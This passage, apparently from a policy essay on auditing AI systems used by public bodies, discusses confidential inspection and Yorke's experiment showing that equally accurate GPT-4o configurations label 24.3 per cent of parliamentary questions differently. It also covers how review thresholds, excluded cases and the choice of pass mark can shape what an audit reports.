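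These are all objections to public disclosure, so delegated inspection can largely accommodate them. Trade secrets are the easiest to handle, because an auditor who must keep them confidential and has no stake in a rival company can read them without harming the developer. An auditor can also report the danger of misuse without adding to it. She might publish that a model's safeguards failed in 12 of 200 attempts, along with how serious the failures were and whether the company had fixed them, but keep the successful prompts secret.

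Security is harder, because every extra person with access is someone a thief could bribe or deceive. That is a reason for a small team to work on the company's premises and leave sensitive files there, but the team can still keep some record of its work. The company could store the auditors' notes in a sealed archive that only a regulator or a second auditor may open.

Abiri identifies two causes of opacity, secrecy and complexity. Publishing the benefits vendor's source code would end only the secrecy. An inspector can help with both, as long as she is allowed to publish her reasons as well as her conclusion.

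These reasons rarely justify hiding who paid the auditor, which kinds of test she ran, how many tests the model failed, or whether the company refused her a file, though companies may want to hide these facts too. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a company should give a reason and a time limit for anything it withholds, and should never hide that a record exists. Outsiders would then know what to ask for, and a supervisor would read the full record.

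### When equally accurate systems disagree

An inspector with full access still has to choose what to test, and Yorke's experiment shows how much can depend on that choice. She used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to sort 1,200 questions into 21 policy topics. Members of parliament had put the questions to British prime ministers between 1997 and 2008. Human researchers had already labelled them, so she could count how often the model's labels matched theirs. She compared eight configurations, any of which a public body might reasonably have chosen. They differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples or asked for reasoning before the answer.

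The eight configurations matched the human labels between 68.2 and 70.3 per cent of the time, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But the choice of configuration changed the label on 24.3 per cent of the questions, which a buyer who saw only the match rates might not realise.

Two systems can be equally accurate and still disagree if they make their mistakes on different cases. Suppose two versions of the benefits software each judge 70 of 100 declarations correctly. They agree on every file if they are wrong about the same 30 people, but give opposite verdicts on 60 files if their mistakes don't overlap. A claimant's payments could then depend on which version the office installed, even though an audit of overall accuracy would rate the two as equal.

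Yorke's results cover 1,199 questions, because one answer was missing, and divide up as follows:

| How the eight configurations labelled a question | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All matched the human label | 717 | 60% |
| Some matched it and others didn't | 215 | 18% |
| All gave the same label, but not the human one | 191 | 16% |
| None matched it, and they also disagreed with one another | 76 | 6% |

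The 191 questions show why agreement between configurations shouldn't be treated as proof, especially since all eight used the same model. The human label also isn't always the only reasonable one. The researchers and five configurations filed one member of parliament's question about a women's refuge in financial trouble under law and crime, but the other three configurations chose social welfare.

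When Yorke ran the same configuration five times, the labels for 5.4 per cent of the questions changed at least once, so some of the disagreement between configurations is probably ordinary variation from run to run.

She then kept only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed. The model had labelled 717 of the remaining 908 correctly, or 79.0 per cent, whereas her default configuration had scored 69.6 per cent on the full set. A vendor that had to reach 75 per cent would now pass, although no label had changed. The exclusions were uneven across topics and removed half of the questions about public lands.

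Yorke also tried a common safeguard, sending uncertain answers to a person. Her rule flagged any answer whose score, a number she extracted from the model's output, was below 0.99. Depending on the configuration, it flagged between 0.9 and 41.0 per cent of the answers. In an office that receives 30,000 reports a year, caseworkers would review 270 reports at the lowest rate and 12,300 at the highest. In both cases, the office could truthfully tell the public that a person checks the uncertain answers.

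The rule was useful for picking out doubtful answers in the default configuration. It flagged 36 per cent of the answers, and the rest were right 83.6 per cent of the time. These figures imply that the flagged answers were right only about 45 per cent of the time. When the model was instructed to reason step by step, the rule flagged almost nothing, and the remaining answers were hardly more accurate than the full set. Yorke cautions that the score in that case may come from a point in the text before the final answer, so it may not measure confidence in that answer. An auditor would need to examine how the office calculates the score as well as the threshold it applies.

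The experiment covers one task and one rather old model, and Yorke didn't observe any human reviewers. Newer models may well label more questions correctly. Auditors can't apply her percentages to benefits software, but the results show what they could miss by asking only for overall accuracy. Yorke also lost the raw outputs when someone deleted the cloud storage that held them, and could analyse only eight of her original 17 configurations. Auditors would face the same problem if an office didn't keep its test results.

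### Who chooses the test?

Yorke then examined 37 British and EU documents to see what organisations are expected to check. Both sets call for testing, monitoring and human oversight. Some British guidance directly addresses AI systems that give different answers to the same prompt. For example, a guide by several national audit offices recommends running a prompt several times. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently. But the passages Yorke cites set no limit on how much results may vary, and none specifically addresses how leaving out disputed cases raises reported accuracy.

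Providers and public bodies choose most of the measures and pass marks themselves. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must define them before testing. One British framework gives an example pass mark, which is that reviewers find more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs acceptable. A British form for public records of AI tools lets offices omit the model's specification for some off-the-shelf products, so an outsider might not know which model to test. The British documents seldom specify what happens if a system fails a check.

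Yorke found these gaps in what the documents require, which may differ from what public bodies do. An AI assistant helped her classify the passages. She checked every entry herself but doesn't report whether a second researcher would have classified them the same way.

She accepts that different services need different tests. She proposes that organisations justify their choice in a short record. It would list the version they tested, the cases they left out, anything else they hadn't tested, the answers that changed between runs, the rule for human review and the person responsible. Nobody has yet tested whether such a record improves scrutiny, but critics would at least know where to start.

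The critic also needs someone who has to answer, because an auditor can calculate everything correctly and still mislead people by her choice of test. Suppose the benefits software is right about 98 per cent of 9,000 salaried claimants and 80 per cent of 1,000 shift workers. Its overall accuracy is

(0.98 × 9,000 + 0.80 × 1,000) / 10,000 = 96.2 per cent

The software passes if the pass mark is 95 per cent overall, but fails if it must reach 95 per cent in each group. Two honest auditors with the same data could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and repeating their calculations wouldn't show which conclusion the office should act on. Whoever picks the test decides whether good results for salaried staff can make up for 200 wrong reports about shift workers and, like the choice of k, that isn't a decision for statisticians alone.

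The office could publish the planned tests before the audit, invite claimants' groups to propose others, and give reasons for any it rejects. It wouldn't have to run every proposed test, but another body should be able to order one that the office has refused without a good reason. California's working groups could give outsiders a similar say in general standards. In Illinois, the developer writes the framework and then hires the auditor who checks whether the developer has followed it.
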